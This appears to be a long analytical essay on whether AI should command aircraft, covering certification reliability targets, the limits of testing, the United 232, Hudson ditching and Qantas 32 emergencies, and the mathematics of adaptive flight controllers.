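# AI in command of aircraft: coping with the unforeseen against proof of correct behaviour

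## What commanding an aircraft involves and what certification asks for

Aviation authorities let software control an aircraft once its makers have shown, by analysis and by tests against written requirements, that it behaves correctly. Artificial intelligence (AI) trained on data fits this procedure badly, because nobody writes down in advance what it should do in each case. The same property might let it cope with emergencies that no designer foresaw, where today's automation often disconnects and leaves the crew to improvise. Whether such a system should have authority over a flight depends on how many disasters it would prevent and cause, and on how much of this anyone can establish beforehand.

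### Three layers of the command loop

The command loop is the chain from sensing through deciding to moving the controls, including the captain's decisions about where to go and what to give up. Its innermost layer keeps the aircraft stable. When a gust lifts one wing, the ailerons, hinged surfaces near the wingtips, must deflect to bring it down again. On a fly-by-wire airliner, where electrical signals have replaced the cables between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces, flight control computers move the ailerons. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, put the sampling rate of a digital flight control system at about ten inputs a second or more. The computers also limit what the pilot can command with the stick, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based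 Systems*, give protection against pilot error as one reason for using fly-by-wire.

The next level up is following a path. The crew enters a heading, an altitude or a whole route, and the autopilot follows it, at some airports all the way down to the runway. The autopilot works over seconds and minutes. It has no representation of why the route was chosen, so it will follow a route into a thunderstorm as exactly as any other.

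The outermost layer is deciding what to do, such as whether to divert, whether to shut down an engine that still gives some thrust, or whether to land heavy now or burn off fuel for half an hour first. In today's airliners people make these decisions, and the law gives the captain final authority. American operating rules allow the pilot in command to break any of them as far as an emergency requires. In effect, the rule-writers accepted that they had not foreseen everything.

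In normal flight the layers are clearly separate, but damage makes them depend on one another. A crew that has lost some of its controls may have to find out by trial how the aircraft still responds, and how it responds determines which runways they can still reach. AI could be used at any layer, but proving it correct is harder at the higher ones. Engineers can specify good stabilising (wings level again within so many seconds, without overshoot), but nobody has a comparable specification for a good decision to ditch.

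### Failure conditions and the one-in-a-billion target

The main US guidance for the systems of large airliners is *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It explains one way to comply with the FAA's safety rule, though applicants may propose others. The method sorts failure conditions, meaning the effects of a failure on the aircraft and the people in it, into five classes. Conditions with worse effects must be rarer. The letters in the last column grade how rigorously a company must develop the system, and they come from industry standards that the FAA recognises.

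| Failure condition | Effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About one in a thousand | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | About one in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, an overloaded crew, a few serious or fatal injuries | About one in 10 million | B |
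| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About one in a billion | A |

The probability is an average per flight hour. Analysts divide the number of times they expect the condition to occur over the whole life of every aircraft of the type by the total hours those aircraft will fly. Certification also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophic condition. For this purpose, designers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however reliable it has been.

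The figure of one in a billion has a rough derivation. According to *AMJ25.1309*, older European advisory material on the same subject, regulators began with a tolerable risk of one in 10 million per hour for all the failure conditions that would prevent a safe landing, and divided it equally among them. The result of one in a billion each implies about a hundred such conditions per aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini applied the figure to a fleet of a thousand aircraft in service for 30 years and got about a one-in-ten chance that a given catastrophic failure ever happens. (This implies roughly 3,300 flying hours per aircraft per year.) Since an airliner has many critical systems, they did not find the requirement excessive.

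It is harder to say whether anyone meets this requirement. In most cases the FAA considers a calculated probability insufficient on its own, because the analysis contains too much uncertainty, and wants engineering judgment as well. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) goes further, describing the expensive analyses behind such claims, across regulated industries, as "so often wrong".

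Software fits the scheme awkwardly because it does not wear out. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, argued that a program either meets its specification from the first day or does not, and that it fails at random only in the sense that its inputs arrive in a random sequence. Engineers also cannot test every state of a complex system, so the FAA accepts development assurance in place of exhaustive testing. Under this approach, the company follows a disciplined process for finding and correcting errors in requirements, design and code, and the process becomes stricter as the possible harm grows.

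Littlewood and Strigini criticised this arrangement in 1993. The software standard of the time set no numerical requirement because its drafters had found no method they trusted for estimating the probability of a remaining error. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that regulators require a very low failure probability and, since nobody can prove it, certify by "some other, insufficient method". *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), which looked back after some 20 years, reported that some readers had called this a caricature. Others had argued that certifying without demonstrating a one-in-a-billion failure probability was right, because nobody could demonstrate it. The dispute concerned ordinary software, which at least has a specification.

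### Traceability and the weights of a neural network

The current software standard is DO-178C, which the American body RTCA publishes, and its central principle is traceability. Engineers break a requirement such as "when the wing nears the angle at which it stalls, lower the nose" into finer requirements, then write code and tests for each. Every requirement must have code and a passed test, and every piece of code must have a requirement that justifies it. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in each decision in the code can change that decision's outcome by itself. An inspector can therefore trace why the software lowered the nose back to a requirement that one person wrote and another reviewed.

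A neural network's behaviour cannot be traced line by line to requirements. The network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products, passes the result on if it is positive, and repeats this many times. During training, a program adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs match a large set of examples. In a small network with 10,000 weights, the code that does the multiplying can be traced to a requirement, and a handful of inputs would exercise every line of it. But the network's behaviour depends on the values of the weights. No requirement states that weight 4,217 should be 0.38, and no reviewer can tell what would happen in flight if it were 0.41, because almost every output depends on almost every weight. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes the same difficulty. Engineers can trace an output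 of conventional software through its documented logic, whereas a trained model's output often comes from relationships it learned from data. High accuracy is not enough, because engineers also need to know how the model performs in conditions that differ from its training data.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing standards are inadequate because development has shifted from being driven by requirements to being driven by data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is working on a substitute called "learning assurance", in which developers justify the data and the training process as carefully as they once justified code. Industry bodies have been drafting a matching standard, which Werner and colleagues expected to appear in 2026.

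Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that good development practice is evidence that a program may have no faults, but little evidence of how often it would fail if it had some. It is reasonable to hope that a short, carefully specified program has no faults. But it is hard to say what that would mean for a learned component (software whose behaviour comes from training), because the training examples show what to do only for certain inputs.

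### Common, rare and unforeseen situations

For a learned component, developers can write down the conditions in which they intend it to work, called its operational design domain. Werner and colleagues describe this as a list of operating parameters, such as airspeed, altitude or visibility, with the range and distribution of each. Developers then check whether their data covers the list. Carmakers use the same term for the conditions in which a whole vehicle may drive, whereas EASA calls the system-level version the operational domain and reserves "operational design domain" for the AI part. Carmakers mostly build their domains from scenarios, but Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, proposed building aeronautical ones from parameters and from categories of data the software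 can receive.

Common situations inside the domain are the least worrying. Any reasonable data set contains thousands of approaches in a light crosswind, so ordinary test statistics can measure how well the component handles them.

Rare situations inside the domain are harder because every parameter lies within its range and only the combination is unusual, such as a strong crosswind at a short, wet runway high in the mountains with one engine out. Ten parameters with ten bands each make ten billion combinations, so a data set of 100 million examples covers at most 1 per cent of them. But designers know that these combinations exist, so they can rank them by danger and generate examples of the most dangerous ones in a simulator.

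A list of operating parameters cannot include a situation nobody foresaw. In 1982 a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash near Java at night and lost thrust on all four engines. A list written the year before would probably have included icing but not ash. This also limits a popular safeguard, a monitor that raises an alarm when the aircraft leaves its operational design domain. Such a monitor works well for dangers the designers knew about and excluded, but in the ash cloud, airspeed, altitude and outside temperature could all have stayed within their ranges until the engines stopped.

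For structures, certification deals with the unforeseeable through safety margins, which the FAA lists among the principles of sound design because they allow for undefined or unforeseeable conditions. A wing spar that can carry 50% more than the worst expected load will survive many surprises, including some that nobody could have predicted. Littlewood and Strigini explained that this does not carry over to software, because software has no single quantity like load for which an engineer can build in a margin, and its failures come from particular combinations of events that need not look stressful. A neural network seems better placed, since small changes in input usually produce small changes in output, but nothing keeps its output near a sensible value when the input is far from its training data.

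### What failure-free hours can show

If nobody can trace the system's behaviour to requirements, one option is to fly it for a long time and see whether it fails. If it fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing no failure in T hours is e^(−λT). The 95 per cent upper confidence bound on λ is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 per cent. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λT = 2.996, so after T hours without a failure the bound is about 3/T per hour.

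A thousand failure-free hours therefore support a claim of about three failures in a thousand per hour. A claim of one in a billion per hour requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. The fleet of a thousand airliners in Littlewood and Strigini's example would still need about 900 years. In principle, modifying the software or retraining the network restarts the count, because an attempted repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removed.

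Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in a slightly different way. For a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, they calculated that a tester would wait an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, to see a single failure. Testing ten copies at once would reduce the wait to 114,000 years, and they noted that cost rarely allows more than ten. Littlewood and Strigini found that someone with no prior opinion who watches a system run without failure for some period should give it an even chance of running that long again without failure. Someone who tests a system for a thousand hours and then expects it to run for a million must therefore have held nearly all of that confidence before the test.

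Both pairs of researchers considered several ways around this arithmetic. One is to track how a program improves as its faults are removed and extrapolate the trend. Butler and Finelli did this for six experimental programs, and finding just the last fault that kept each program from meeting the target would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Redundancy is a more attractive option. If three teams write three versions of the program and the aircraft follows the majority, the system fails only when at least two versions fail together. If each version failed once in a million executions, independently of the others, this would happen about three times in a trillion. Aircraft designers routinely use this reasoning for hardware. For software, the calculation depends on whether the versions really fail independently, and an experiment by Knight and Leveson, with 27 versions of one program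 each run on a million inputs, found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard to handle correctly, whoever writes the program. The same probably holds, perhaps more strongly, for networks that learned from the same data.

Simulation is now the most promising way around the long testing times, since computers can run enormous numbers of simulated flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that this had eased the problem of duration. But the simulator may be inaccurate, and so may whatever judges whether each simulated flight went well. Formal verification proves mathematically that software has a stated property for all inputs in a stated range, so it does not rely on sampling. However, it too applies to a description of the aircraft and its surroundings that somebody had to write.

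They suggested that people stop pretending that systems can be proved correct when they cannot. Society could instead set a less demanding target for these systems, at least for their first years of service, and debate it openly as a question of acceptable risk.

### The trade-off as an inequality

A less demanding target makes sense when the present arrangement is already dangerous. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery. Human surgeons fail fairly often, so even a moderately dependable robot could lower the risk, partly by acting where a surgeon could not. The case for AI in command of an aircraft has the same form.

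Let unforeseen emergencies arise at a rate of u per flight hour. Let c be the chance that one of them ends in disaster under present arrangements, and a the chance that it does so with the AI in command. The AI will also cause some disasters of its own on flights that would otherwise have been uneventful, at an hourly rate of h. The present rate of disaster from these sources is u × c. With the AI it becomes u × a + h. So AI command pays if

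u(c − a) > h.

Some invented numbers illustrate how this changes the burden of proof. Suppose an unforeseen emergency occurs once in a million hours, half of these emergencies now end in disaster, and only a fifth would with the AI in command (u = one in a million, c = 0.5, a = 0.2). The gain is then 3 in 10 million per hour. To show with 95 per cent confidence that h is below that, 3/T must be less than 3 in 10 million, which requires about 10 million failure-free hours. The fleet of a thousand would fly them in three years. A single disaster during the test would raise the requirement to about 16 million hours.

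On these figures, the AI could cause disasters at 300 times the one-in-a-billion standard without raising the total number. Suppose h were one in 10 million, which is 100 times too high for certification as a catastrophic failure condition. Every 10 million hours of flying would then bring three disasters, two that the AI failed to prevent and one that it caused, compared with five under present arrangements. Insisting on the standard would mean losing two more aircraft over those hours. Regulators discuss this kind of reasoning as "net safety benefit".

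The result depends heavily on u. If unforeseen emergencies occurred once in 100 million hours, with c and a as before, the gain would shrink to 3 in a billion and the test would lengthen to a billion hours. The safer flying already is, the less an AI can improve safety and the longer it takes to show that the AI does no harm. That favours trying it first in kinds of flying where the present risk is high, rather than on scheduled airlines.

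A larger difficulty is estimating a. Test hours bound h because ordinary flights are plentiful and resemble one another. Estimating a the same way would require a sample of unforeseen emergencies, which a test team cannot draw because anything it puts into the simulator has been foreseen. The team can measure how the AI handles imagined emergencies, or old ones with the details changed. But a test result predicts performance in service only if the test cases are statistically representative of service, as Littlewood and Strigini stressed, and there is no population of unforeseen emergencies to sample from. The imagined cases are also likely to be easier, since the people who imagined them probably trained the system on something similar.

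Waiting for real emergencies would provide little evidence about a. If emergencies occur once in a million hours, the 10 million hours that suffice to bound h would include about ten. If the AI lost the aircraft in two of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a would run from about 0.03 to 0.56, which includes 0.5, the value for the crews it was meant to outperform. Later emergencies might also have nothing in common with those ten.

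The value of c is not well established either. The FAA considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to crew error. Where a safety analysis relies on the crew to respond to a failure, the applicant checks that the warning is recognisable and the workload tolerable, and may then count the response as successful. Accident records give some idea of how crews fare in situations nobody planned for, but they probably make c look too high, because a strange emergency that ends in a normal landing is documented less thoroughly than a crash. Still, people have a record in such situations over several decades and many types of aircraft, while a new AI has none.

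The records do give the product u × c, the rate at which unforeseen emergencies destroy aircraft now. This is a ceiling on the benefit, because even an AI that never lost an aircraft in an emergency could not prevent more losses than that. If testing cannot push the bound on h below the ceiling, it cannot show a benefit, whatever anyone assumes about a. If it can, whether the AI would be a benefit still depends on a. With the invented numbers, a perfect AI (a = 0) would prevent 5 disasters in 10 million hours, and one that lost every such emergency (a = 1) would add 5, in both cases before counting h. Test hours on ordinary flights do not show where a real system would fall between these two results, so the evidence has to come from past emergencies and from what their crews had to work out for themselves.

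## United 232, US Airways 1549 and Qantas 32: emergencies no procedure covered

### United 232: steering with the throttles

On 19 July 1989 a United Airlines DC-10 was cruising at 37,000 feet, a little over an hour out of Denver, when the fan disk of its tail engine broke apart. The gauges for all three hydraulic systems fell to zero. Hydraulic pressure moves every control surface on a DC-10, with no manual back-up. The aircraft began a descending right turn that neither pilot could stop with the normal controls. The captain then reduced thrust on the left engine, and the wings came level.

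Douglas, the manufacturer, had planned for hydraulic failure by installing three systems, each powered by a different engine and piped along a separate route. The aircraft could fly on any one of them. In *United Airlines Flight 232* (1990), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found that engine fragments had cut the pipes of two systems in the tail. The third was lost because its pumps were on the engine that failed. Douglas, the FAA and United had all considered a total loss of hydraulics so unlikely that pilots needed no procedure for it.

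In 1985, four years before United 232, a Boeing 747 in Japan lost all four of its hydraulic systems. Its crew tried to steer with the engines, and more than 500 people died. The emergency on United 232 was therefore "unforeseen" only because people had dismissed a failure they knew about. Engineers assembling a training set in 1988 would probably have left it out for the same reason.

United's maintenance base couldn't tell the crew anything they didn't already know. An off-duty DC-10 instructor among the passengers offered to help, and the captain put him in charge of the throttles. He needed one hand for each, because the aircraft kept pulling to the right and the two remaining engines required different settings.

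More thrust on the right swings an airliner's nose left, which also rolls the aircraft left into a turn because its wings are swept back and tilted upwards. Pitch is harder to control with thrust. With the tail surfaces fixed, the aircraft keeps returning to one speed. Below that speed the wings give too little lift, so the aircraft descends, speeds up, overshoots, climbs and slows down again. This oscillation, the phugoid, takes about a minute per cycle in a large jet, and a pilot with working elevators damps it without noticing. A pilot with only throttles has to add power just as the nose comes down and cut it as soon as the nose begins to rise. The manoeuvres needed for landing could take 20 to 40 seconds to have their full effect, so the crew had to correct errors that they could not yet see.

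United 232 reached Sioux City, Iowa, 44 minutes after the failure and lined up with a closed runway, flying at about 215 knots and sinking at 1,620 feet a minute. At about 100 feet, the nose and the right wing dropped. The wingtip hit first, and the aircraft broke up and burned. Officially, 111 of the 296 people aboard died. Another passenger died 31 days later, but the rules class his injuries as serious instead of fatal. The other 184 survived.

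The NTSB then had airline captains, instructors and test pilots fly the same approach in a simulator matched to the flight recorder data. They could control the speed, touchdown point, direction or sink rate separately, but almost never all at once. Landing at a chosen point and speed was "a highly random event". The NTSB concluded that training would not help, and that nobody could have landed the damaged aircraft successfully on a runway.

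The experiment supports the conclusion about training, but it could not show that a landing was impossible. In 2003 a missile hit a DHL cargo Airbus leaving Baghdad. The aircraft lost all its hydraulics, and its crew landed it on a runway using thrust alone. One success in a different type of aircraft does not make the technique dependable, but it suggests that a landing was possible.

### A controller built after the emergency

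By April 1990 Douglas had given DC-10 operators a procedure, in a letter describing what the simulator pilots had learned. It included moving fuel aft to lower the speed at which the aircraft settles, and aiming for the far end of the runway because the nose tends to drop near the ground. The FAA also required a valve that shuts when one hydraulic system starts losing fluid. The valve preserves enough of that system to move some of the ailerons and slowly adjust the horizontal tail.

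NASA engineers gave the throttles to a computer. With their propulsion-only controller, the pilot dials in a heading and an angle of climb or descent, and the software compares these with the sensor readings many times a second. It changes the thrust of the wing engines together to correct the angle, and in opposite directions to correct the heading. Since it also measures how fast the nose is rising or falling, it can damp the phugoid before a person would notice it. NASA landed an F-15 fighter this way in 1993 and, in August 1995, an MD-11, the airliner that Douglas had developed from the DC-10. The MD-11 was undamaged, so the landing did not reproduce the constant pull to the right that the United crew had to fight.

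This was ordinary control engineering. The controller consists of fixed equations, so engineers can calculate how quickly an oscillation dies out at a given weight and speed, and how slowly the engines can respond before it stops dying out. They can also trace every line of code to a requirement. But the requirement to land an airliner on thrust alone came from the accident, so the controller solves a problem that somebody had already identified. It would be useless if the engines failed.

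The controller also offered little benefit by then. Douglas was already fitting the shut-off valve to every MD-11, which made the kind of failure that had inspired the controller less likely, and airlines never adopted it. That may well have been reasonable, but it shows a weakness of preparing for emergencies one at a time, because each solution has to be worth its cost for a single very rare event. A system that could cope with many kinds of damage would spread that cost, which is much of the appeal of adaptive controllers (software that adjusts itself to a damaged aircraft in flight).

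### US Airways 1549: the price of 35 seconds

On 15 January 2009 an Airbus A320 with 155 people aboard hit a flock of Canada geese about 3,000 feet above New York, shortly after leaving LaGuardia airport. Both engines lost almost all their thrust. Three and a half minutes later the crew ditched in the Hudson River. Everyone survived, five of them with serious injuries.

The crew of US Airways 1549 had a checklist for losing both engines. According to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), Airbus had written it for failures above 20,000 feet, because airliners spend most of their time at high altitude, and had not considered one for low altitude. One of its first steps was to fly at 300 knots so that the airflow would help restart the engines, but the aircraft never exceeded 214. The checklist also included two 30-second waits, and its advice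 on ditching was in the third part, but the crew did not have time to finish the first. More usefully, within seconds of the strike the captain had started the auxiliary power unit, a source of electricity independent of the main engines, although it was eleventh on the list.

He told investigators that turning back to LaGuardia would have been an "irrevocable choice", because if he then could not reach the runway, he would have had nowhere else to land. To test whether he could have reached a runway, the investigators put pilots in an Airbus simulator, told them exactly what would happen, and had them turn for an airport as soon as they lost thrust. Eight of 15 usable runs ended in a successful landing. Pilots landed on runway 13 at LaGuardia in five of seven runs, on runway 22 in two of six, and at Teterboro airport in New Jersey in one of two. The single run with a 35-second delay, to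 allow for the time a real crew needs to recognise the damage and choose a course, failed.

One failed run is weak evidence, but even with no delay, briefed pilots who had no decision to make missed the runway nearly half the time. A real aircraft that fell short would have come down in a city. According to NTSB documents reported in CBS News's *NTSB: Sully Could Have Made it Back to LaGuardia*, ditching was the better choice under the circumstances, though it wasn't safe either. The structural certification for ditching assumed that the aircraft would meet the water on a path half a degree below horizontal, but the angle was between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees in 11 of 12 simulated ditchings and 3.4 degrees in the real one.

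A computer needs much less than 35 seconds to plan a glide. Paul, Hole and colleagues (2017), in *Flight Trajectory Planning for Fixed-Wing Aircraft in Loss of Thrust Emergencies*, wrote a planner at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and applied it to this flight. It contains no learned component. It describes the aircraft by its glide ratio g₀, the distance it covers in straight flight for each foot of height it loses. In a turn banked at angle θ the ratio falls to

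g = g₀ cos θ,

while the radius of the turn is

r = v² / (G tan θ),

where v is the airspeed and G is the acceleration due to gravity. For an A320 at 225 knots, with a straight glide ratio of 17.25, a 20-degree bank gives a ratio of 16.2 and a radius of about 12,300 feet. A 45-degree bank gives 12.2 and about 4,500 feet. So the steep turn uses up height faster but shortens the route. The planner joins a turn, a straight line and another turn into the shortest path to each runway, then checks the height left at the end. If there is too much, it adds spirals or a longer final approach.

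Paul and colleagues ran their trajectory planner from Flight 1549's recorded positions at four-second intervals after the bird strike. They used a glide ratio of 17.25:1 for an aircraft with no thrust, and 19:1 to account for the small amount of thrust the left engine still produced.

| Seconds after the strike | LaGuardia runways within reach, glide ratio 17.25 | LaGuardia runways within reach, glide ratio 19 |
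|---|---|---|
| 4 to 12 | 13 and 22 | 13, 22 and 31 |
| 16 to 24 | 13 and 22 | 13 and 22 |
| 28 | 13 | 13 and 22 |
| 32 | None | 13 and 22 |
| 36 | None | 13 |
| 40 | None | None |

The air traffic controller first offered a runway about 55 seconds after the strike, when both columns read "none". Paul and colleagues concluded that with this information, the crew could have avoided the river.

That seems too strong. The last paths required 45-degree banks, much steeper than airliners normally fly. The calculation also assumed the best gliding speed of about 225 knots, but the recorder showed about 185 for much of the period. Gaining 40 knots in a glide uses roughly 700 feet of height, though the aircraft would regain some of that when it slowed down to land. The planner did not account for terrain, and its designers left uncertainty about wind, thrust and pilot error for later work. It also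 found no path to Teterboro, although the researchers had managed to land there in their simulator.

The more ambitious part of the design was to measure the true glide ratio in flight, so that the planner could adjust to any damage to the aircraft. The measurement required ten seconds of steady descent. Flight 1549 kept climbing for about 16 seconds after the strike, so the first measurement could have come at about 26 seconds, just before the last runway went out of reach at the lower ratio. Until then, the planner would have had to use a preset ratio.

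If the tool only advises, the way it chooses between runways worries me less than you might expect from these timings, but it would matter a great deal if the tool were in command.

The planner's ranking used six equally weighted measures, including average height, path length and number of turns. None measured the probability of reaching the runway or the harm if the aircraft fell short, so the formula did not account for the captain's reason for choosing the river, which was that he could not risk being wrong. At the lower glide ratio, the planner ranked runway 22 first until 20 seconds after the strike, but the NTSB's pilots missed that runway in four of six runs. They did better on runway 13, which the planner ranked second, though the samples are small.

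### Qantas 32: fifty minutes of messages

The crew of Qantas flight 32 had more time and far more information. The Airbus A380 left Singapore for Sydney on 4 November 2010 with 469 people aboard. As it climbed through 7,000 feet, one of its four engines burst. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reported in *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013) that the aircraft's structure and systems were significantly damaged, and that the crew dealt with many failures before landing safely back at Singapore.

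Airbus cockpits have a central monitor, called ECAM, that displays each fault the aircraft detects and the actions the crew should take. After the engine burst, it displayed many messages in quick succession. Aircrew Buzz (2010), a blog quoting the ATSB's preliminary report, listed warnings that two of the remaining engines were in a degraded mode and that a hydraulic system had a fault. The crew flew a holding pattern while they worked through the procedures, which took about 50 minutes.

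The crew did not follow every instruction. Early on, they followed the engine-failure procedure, which started an automatic transfer of fuel from the outer wing tanks to the inner ones. Later messages told them to transfer more fuel to correct a growing imbalance. By then they knew that fuel was leaking from the wing and could not tell which pipes were intact, so they left the fuel where it was. The program that calculates landing distance gave no result at first. The crew removed its allowance for a wet runway, since the runway was dry, and got a result with about 100 metres to spare.

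Each message could be right about its own component and still recommend something unwise for the aircraft as a whole. Airbus had written the procedures mostly for separate faults, and nobody could have written one for every combination. An AI might have weighed all the messages together faster than the crew did, but the crew were not short of time. It matters more that the pilots could overrule ECAM. They decided whether to follow its recommendations, so a bad one led only to some minutes of discussion. If the same software had been able to carry out its own procedures, it could have pumped fuel towards a leak.

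Some of what the crews knew came from outside the cockpit. On Qantas 32, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, the second officer walked through the cabin to examine the damage and reported a trail of leaking fuel about half a metre wide. On United 232, the instructor went back to look at the wings and the flight engineer found the damage to the tail. An AI in command would need cameras covering those areas, or somebody to send. Both flights also had more help than an airline can count on. The DC-10 had a total of four pilots and flight engineers in its cockpit, and the A380 had five pilots because two extra captains were aboard for a routine check.

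### How often pilots cause accidents and how often they prevent them

The share of accidents caused by human error depends on whose errors are counted. People who want to automate the cockpit often cite a figure of about 80 per cent, as does the chief executive of Merlin, an American company developing an AI pilot. The NTSB attributed the United 232 accident to weaknesses in the airline's inspections, which had missed a crack about half an inch long in the fan disk 760 flights earlier. Missing the crack was a human error, but replacing the pilots with an AI would not have prevented it.

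The percentage of accidents attributed to pilots also rises when machines improve. Suppose equipment failures and pilot errors cause eight accidents each, so pilots account for half. If better engines cut the accidents caused by equipment failures to two, pilots account for 80 per cent, even though they perform no worse than before. The percentage also leaves out the accidents that pilots prevent, and an airline that removed its pilots would lose their ability to prevent them.

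Jon Holbrook, a researcher at NASA, and his colleagues tried to estimate this missing number. They started from observations of normal airline flights, in which pilots dealt with an aircraft malfunction on about one flight in five. They compared this rate with accident counts, accepted the 80 per cent figure, and estimated that pilots successfully manage well over 100,000 malfunctions for every accident attributed to human error.

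This ratio is not a count of rescues, because most malfunctions are minor. Many would have done no harm if the crew had ignored them, and others need only a checklist that a conventional computer could follow. But the ratio is so large that the argument holds even if very few malfunctions needed a pilot. A million flights would have 200,000 malfunctions and, for illustration, one accident due to human error. If just one of those malfunctions would have destroyed the aircraft without pilots, then pilots prevent as many accidents as they cause. If ten would have, pilots prevent ten times as many as they cause. Nobody has measured the real fraction, since nobody can fly the same flights again without a crew, but one in 200,000 is a small fraction to require.

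Even so, Holbrook's comparison does not show whether AI would do better. AI would also manage malfunctions, including most of the routine ones. The trade-off between the flights it would save and the disasters it would cause depends on the few cases that no procedure covers, and his figures do not separate these from the rest.

Famous rescues such as the Hudson ditching cannot fill that gap, because people remember them for how they ended. The 747 crew in Japan also tried to steer with their engines, but their aircraft crashed, and a fair case for human ingenuity has to count that flight as well as Sioux City. Choosing cases because they ended well makes crews look better than they are. Emergencies that ended quietly are thinly recorded, which makes crews look worse than they are, and it is hard to say which bias is larger.

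Hindsight also makes machines look better than they are. NASA's engineers knew which failure their controller had to handle, and Paul and colleagues knew where Flight 1549 had hit the geese. A fairer comparison would freeze the AI and then test it on emergencies that its developers had no part in choosing, including some in which the crew lost the aircraft.

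## Adaptive flight control on the X-15 and the F-15: learning to fly a damaged aircraft

NASA's throttle controller for the MD-11 dealt with one emergency, which accidents had already revealed. An adaptive controller is meant to handle a wider range. It measures how far the aircraft's response departs from the intended response, and changes its own settings in flight to reduce the difference. It doesn't need to diagnose the damage, so the same software might cope with a jammed tail surface, a bent wing or something nobody has imagined. This learning during flight is called online learning. It takes place in the innermost layer of the command loop, which keeps the aircraft stable.

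### The reference model, the error and the update law

One of the most common designs is model-reference adaptive control. Engineers begin with a reference model, an equation for an aircraft that handles well. Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, in *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, used a simple one for roll when they tested three adaptive controllers on a NASA F/A-18 fighter. With round numbers for illustration, it might be

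dpₘ/dt = −2pₘ + 2r,

where pₘ is the desired roll rate in degrees per second and r is the rate the pilot requests with the stick. If the pilot requests 10, pₘ rises towards 10 and covers about 63 per cent of the distance in half a second. The term −2pₘ represents damping, the air's resistance to rolling.

The real aircraft obeys a similar equation, but the controller does not know its damping, a:

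dp/dt = ap + 2u.

Here p is the actual roll rate and u is the command that reaches the control surfaces. On a healthy aircraft a is −2, and the controller can pass on the pilot's request unchanged. In one of the F/A-18 tests, simulated damage reduced the roll damping by 117 per cent, which would turn −2 into +0.34. Any roll then doubles about every two seconds.

To counter this, the controller adds a correction proportional to the measured roll rate, so that u = r + θp. The roll rate then follows

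dp/dt = (a + 2θ)p + 2r.

If θ were −1.17, the damaged aircraft would behave exactly like the reference model. The controller cannot calculate that number without knowing a, so it searches for it. It computes the tracking error, e = pₘ − p, and changes θ at the rate

dθ/dt = Γep,

where Γ is the adaptation gain. Suppose the aircraft is rolling right faster than the model. Then p is positive and e is negative, so θ falls and the ailerons push harder against the roll. When the error disappears, θ stops changing.

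There is a proof that this works. Let φ be the distance of θ from its ideal value, and combine the two errors in a single quantity, V = e²/2 + φ²/Γ. Then dV/dt = −2e², so V falls whenever e is not zero, and e must eventually die away. This holds for every value of a and every positive Γ. The proof guarantees that the aircraft will end up matching the model for the commands it actually receives, but not that θ will reach −1.17. If the pilot flies straight for a minute, there is little error, and θ may stay at a wrong value until the next turn.

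The proof also assumes that the damage has a form that θp can cancel. In simulation, Hanson and colleagues' simplest law cancelled such damage very well. When the damage had another form, the law could not eliminate the error and kept adapting until the control surfaces were moving as fast as they could and the aircraft became unstable. Some damage is beyond any update law, as on United 232, where the control surfaces had no hydraulic pressure and could not respond to commands.

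### Why faster learning can be worse

Another assumption is that the aircraft responds to a command at once. Sensors, computers and hydraulic actuators all add delay, and a simpler correction shows what this does. Suppose damage makes an aircraft roll right at 10 degrees per second with the stick centred, while the reference model has a roll rate of zero. Ten times a second, the controller increases its opposing correction by a fraction γ of the roll rate it measures. If corrections act immediately, each step multiplies the roll rate by 1 − γ. If they take 0.2 seconds to act, the roll rate follows

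p(k+1) = p(k) − γp(k−2),

where k counts the steps.

| Seconds after the damage | γ = 0.2, no delay | γ = 0.8, no delay | γ = 0.2, delay of 0.2 s | γ = 0.8, delay of 0.2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.2 | 6.4 | 0.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.4 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 6.0 | −6.0 |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 2.4 | −15.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | −0.3 | 21.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 | −0.4 | 10.9 |
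| 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −23.3 |

The high gain is far better when there is no delay. With the delay, the controller at this gain keeps adding corrections before the earlier ones have taken effect, so the aircraft rolls past level and swings more and more widely. The system is stable with this delay only if γ is below about 0.62. An engineer who knows the delay can stay below that limit, but damage may lengthen the delay too. If it grew to 0.8 seconds, even the lower gain of 0.2 would be unstable.

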